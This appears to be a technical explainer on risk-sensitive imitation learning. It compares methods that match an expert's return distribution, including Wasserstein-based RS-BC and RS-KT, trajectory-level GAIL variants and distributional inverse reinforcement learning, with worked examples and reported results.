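Their proposal addresses two weaknesses of CVaR-based imitation. The first is that matching the mean and a single CVaR leaves most of the distribution unconstrained. Suppose an expert's return is 20 on the worst tenth of runs and 60 on the rest. A learner that gets 0 on 5% of runs, 40 on another 5% and 60 on the rest has the same mean of 56 and the same CVaR of 20 at the 10% level. But its worst 5% of runs average 0, while the expert's average 20.

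The other weakness is that RAIL and RS-GAIL produce policies without memory, although the best policy for a CVaR objective generally needs one.

### Distance between return distributions

Lazzati and Metelli measure mismatch by the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions:

$$W = \int |F_\pi(x) - F_E(x)|\,dx$$

Here $F_\pi(x)$ is the share of the learner's runs with a return of at most $x$, and $F_E(x)$ is the expert's share. With equal numbers of runs, one can compute the distance by sorting both sets of returns, pairing worst with worst and best with best, and averaging the differences:

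| | Worst run | | | | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's return | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Learner's return | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The distance is $4/5 = 0.8$, although both means are 4.

A small distance between the return distributions also limits how much their means and CVaRs can differ. The means can differ by at most $W$, because positive and negative differences can cancel in a mean but not in $W$. The CVaRs can differ by at most $W/\alpha$. In the example, the average returns of the worst 20% of runs differ by 1, which is within the limit of 4.

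For returns between 0 and $H$, the variances can differ by at most $4HW$. Changing a return changes its square by at most $2H$ times as much, so the mean squared return can differ by at most $2HW$, and so can the square of the mean. This bound is loose. With $H = 10$, it allows a difference of 32 in the example, more than any variance possible on that range, while the actual variances are 1.2 and 4. But it shrinks to zero with the distance, and the CVaR bound holds at every level at once, so nobody has to choose a level in advance.

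### Comparing whole trajectories

Showing the discriminator complete runs would also make GAIL sensitive to spread. The discriminator would then compare how likely the learner and the expert are to produce each run, instead of how often they visit each state-action pair. A discriminator that is given only single moments cannot distinguish the driver who looks at a phone in scattered seconds from the one who does so throughout 2% of trips, but a whole trip spent on the phone identifies the second driver. If the best discriminator outputs one half for every possible run, the learner and the expert have the same distribution of runs, and therefore the same distribution of returns under every cost function.

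Models that score a language model's whole answer already work on complete trajectories. In control, *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) builds the learner's policy into a discriminator of full-length trajectories, so training the discriminator also trains the policy, without a separate reinforcement learning step. However, a memoryless policy still can't reproduce an expert that uses memory, even if the discriminator sees whole trajectories.

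Matching trajectories can also take an enormous number of demonstrations. Suppose a driver passes 20 traffic lights, each red or green at random, and then parks on the left or the right depending on the exact sequence of colours. There are $2^{20}$ possible sequences, a little over a million. With about that many recordings, about 37% of the sequences will still be missing on average, and the learner will have to guess where to park after each of them, even if it knows exactly how the lights work.

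Lazzati and Metelli prove this in general. With $|S|$ states and $H$ steps, there are tasks on which $(|S|-1)^{H-1} - 1$ demonstrations still leave any algorithm with a substantial error. Real experts seldom respond to every detail of a long run, so the number usually needed is probably much lower, but no method can guarantee a good match to an arbitrary expert with so few.

The same problem affects return distributions if the measure of mismatch is too strict. Lazzati and Metelli construct a reward in which every combination of state, action and time step adds a 1 in its own decimal place, so each trajectory has a unique return. Total variation distance treats two returns as completely different even if they differ only in the tenth decimal place, so matching returns by that measure is as hard as matching trajectories. The Wasserstein distance treats such returns as almost equal.

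### Remembering only the total so far

A policy doesn't need to remember the whole run to reproduce the expert's returns. Lazzati and Metelli prove that it is enough to know the current state, the time step and the reward accumulated so far, $g$. The policy takes each action with the expert's average probability in that situation:

$$\pi(a|s,g) = \frac{P_E(s,\ a,\ g)}{P_E(s,\ g)}$$

where $P_E$ is the probability that the expert is in that situation at the given step. If learner and expert have the same joint distribution of states and running totals at one step, this rule gives them the same joint distribution at the next. At the end of the run the running total is the return, so the return distributions are equal too. The expert in the three-step example, which always ends with a return of 1, needs no other memory.

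The match holds only for the reward that the policy tracks. In the parking example, if all runs have the same return, the learner can ignore the lights and park on either side at random.

There may be far too many running totals to store. With two states, two actions and 20 steps, a reward like the serial number above can produce $4^{19}$ totals, about 275 billion. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each step's reward, which lies between 0 and 1, to the nearest multiple of a grid size $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.05$, only 401 totals are possible, and the policy fits in a table of about 32,000 probabilities.

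Rounding shifts each reward by at most $\theta/2$ and a run's total reward by at most $H\theta/2$. The shift can affect both the expert's and the learner's returns, so the Wasserstein distance between them is at most $H\theta$. This bound is 1 in this example, where returns can range from 0 to 20. A finer grid reduces the error but needs more memory.

### RS-BC and RS-KT

Two algorithms learn such policies from demonstrations. Risk-sensitive behavioural cloning (RS-BC) counts how often the expert took each action for each combination of state, step and rounded running total. RS-KT ("known transition") makes a histogram of the expert's returns, then solves a linear program over occupancy measures to find the policy whose return distribution is closest to it. Because the states in this program include the running total, an occupancy measure does determine the return distribution.

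| | RS-BC | RS-KT |
|---|---|---|
| What it must know | The rewards in the recorded runs | The whole reward function and the transition probabilities |
| Demonstrations for a distance of $\epsilon$ | $\lvert S\rvert\,\lvert A\rvert\,H^6/\epsilon^3$ | $H^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Main computation | Counting | A linear program |

The bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes eight times as many demonstrations for RS-BC and four times as many for RS-KT. Having a hundred times as many states multiplies RS-BC's bound by a hundred but doesn't change RS-KT's. This is because RS-KT uses the demonstrations only to estimate a distribution of single numbers. Ordinary imitation needs more demonstrations as the number of states grows, even when the transition probabilities are known.

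RS-KT needs fewer demonstrations because it ignores how the expert earned its returns. The learner could take a completely different route from the expert's if its returns had the same distribution. This is fine if the reward includes everything that matters, but even then the learner is hardly imitating the expert's behaviour.

Lazzati and Metelli included both algorithms in their simulations with random environments and experts. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's returns with $\theta = 0.05$, for environments with two states and two actions:

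| Expert and task length | Demonstrations | Cloning | RS-BC | RS-KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory, 5 steps | 20 | 0.099 | 0.081 | 0.095 |
| With memory, 5 steps | 300 | 0.072 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| With memory, 5 steps | 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| With memory, 20 steps | 10,000 | 0.151 | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Markovian, 5 steps | 20 | 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.118 |
| Markovian, 5 steps | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

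When the expert had memory, RS-BC and RS-KT kept improving after cloning levelled off. Cloning did best when the expert had no memory, because it had fewer probabilities to estimate. Memory made less difference in larger environments. With 50 states and five actions, cloning's error fell to 0.018, slightly below RS-KT's 0.020, while RS-BC reached 0.005.

RS-KT is much more sensitive to rounding than RS-BC. With $\theta = 0.5$ and five steps, RS-KT's error stayed at 0.106 even with 10,000 demonstrations, which was worse than cloning. RS-BC's error reached 0.022, because even a crude memory is better than none. When the true rewards lay on the grid, RS-KT's error fell to 0.004, the same as RS-BC's.

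RS-KT's main advantage should appear in large environments, but the evidence there is indirect. With 300 states and five actions, RS-BC's error barely fell, from 0.169 with 20 demonstrations to 0.166 with 10,000, while the error of RS-KT's histogram fell from 0.169 to 0.008. Lazzati and Metelli did not run the rest of RS-KT because its linear program, which has about 750,000 unknowns even for a five-step task, would have taken too long. They point out that the final policy's error can be at most twice the histogram's, which is true apart from rounding. RS-KT therefore needs fewer demonstrations, but its linear program soon becomes impractical. Both algorithms are also limited to finite numbers of states and actions.

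### When nobody knows the reward

GAIL's learner has no reward function, so it can't keep a running total. Lazzati and Metelli's version for this setting looks for a policy whose returns match the expert's under every possible reward:

$$\min_\pi \max_r\; W\big(\eta^\pi_r,\, \eta^E_r\big)$$

where $\eta^\pi_r$ and $\eta^E_r$ are the learner's and the expert's return distributions under reward $r$. This has the same form as GAIL's objective, with a search for the reward that best exposes the difference, but it compares distributions instead of expected totals.

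Surprisingly, the obstacle is computation rather than the number of demonstrations. On the order of $|S||A|H^3/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under all rewards at once. But the guarantee for the resulting policy assumes an oracle, a hypothetical program that solves the minimisation exactly when the transition probabilities are known. Lazzati and Metelli leave open whether any efficient algorithm can solve it even approximately.

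A short list of candidate rewards helps only a little, because the policy has to track a separate total for each. With three candidates and 401 possible totals for each, there are about 64 million combinations. Halving RS-BC's error then takes 32 times as many demonstrations. RS-KT needs few extra demonstrations, but its linear program grows with the number of combinations.

### Distributional inverse reinforcement learning

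*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) learns the reward from the demonstrations and treats it as random. For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs a distribution of rewards, for example as a mean, a standard deviation and a skew. The method, DistIRL, compares returns by *first-order stochastic dominance*. The expert's returns dominate the learner's if the expert is no more likely than the learner to get a return below any given threshold. Anyone who prefers higher returns would then choose the expert's distribution, whatever their attitude to risk.

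The reward network is trained to reduce violations of this condition, which it measures by

$$\int \max\big(F_E(z) - F_\pi(z),\, 0\big)\,dz$$

This measure counts only the places where the learner is ahead, unlike the Wasserstein distance. In the five-run example, the learner is ahead only on the best run, by 2, so the violation is $2/5 = 0.4$, whereas comparing means would give zero.

The policy is trained to maximise a simpler objective, a fixed risk measure of its returns under the learned reward (usually the CVaR of the worst 5%) plus an entropy term. Someone therefore has to choose the attitude to risk in advance. The paper reports that the exact choice matters little if it is reasonably close to the expert's, and leaves learning the attitude to risk from demonstrations to future work.

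A test on a small grid shows why this assumption matters. One goal had a reliable reward and the other a noisy one, and a risk-averse expert went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. DistIRL correctly inferred that both goals were valuable and that one was noisy, while a Bayesian method that matched only means missed the noise. But a risk-neutral expert would make the same choices if the second goal had a lower average reward. The demonstrations alone can't separate the two explanations, and the paper does not claim that the recovered reward is unique.

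The researchers also applied DistIRL to 159 recorded sequences of freely moving mice, with dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward, measured at the same time. The inferred average rewards correlated with dopamine levels at about 0.3. With a skewed reward distribution, DistIRL also matched the spread of the dopamine signal better than the Bayesian method did.

The largest test used simulated robots with random penalties. On HalfCheetah, for example, every step above a speed limit had a 10% chance of costing 70 points. The experts had trained with a CVaR objective, and each learner had ten demonstrations and no access to the environment. The table gives average rewards over five training runs:

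| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE, based on expected returns | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

DistIRL came close to the expert on all three robots. On a version of HalfCheetah with skewed rewards, replacing the dominance measure with a comparison of means cut the score from 1.00 to 0.22, on a scale where the worst variant scored 0. These scores are averages, so they are weak evidence about the worst runs, although the paper also shows that DistIRL's return distribution on HalfCheetah was closer to the expert's than the Bayesian method's was. The comparison left out GAIL because it needs to practise in the environment.

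### Adversarial methods in 2026

As of December 2026, no method appears to have combined return distribution matching with adversarial training at scale. Recent adversarial methods still compare the states or state-action pairs that policies visit. The discriminator in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) scores state-action pairs, as in GAIL. *PDM* (2026), a method for legged robots, trains its discriminator to distinguish the states that two policies visit. *TAD* (2026) trains robot policies that take images and language as input, but in its main experiments the discriminator receives only the robot's joint positions at a single moment.

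Robotics researchers already use policies with memory, but giving GAIL's policy a memory would not be enough to combine the two ideas. If the discriminator scores single state-action pairs, training does not push the policy to use its memory to match the spread of returns.

If the reward were known, one could add the time step and the running total of reward to the state that both the policy and the discriminator receive. Matching visits to these larger states would also match the return distribution, for the same reason as in RS-KT. But GAIL's learner isn't given the reward, and the discriminator's cost is a poor substitute because it changes in every round of training, so the same history would have a different running total each time.
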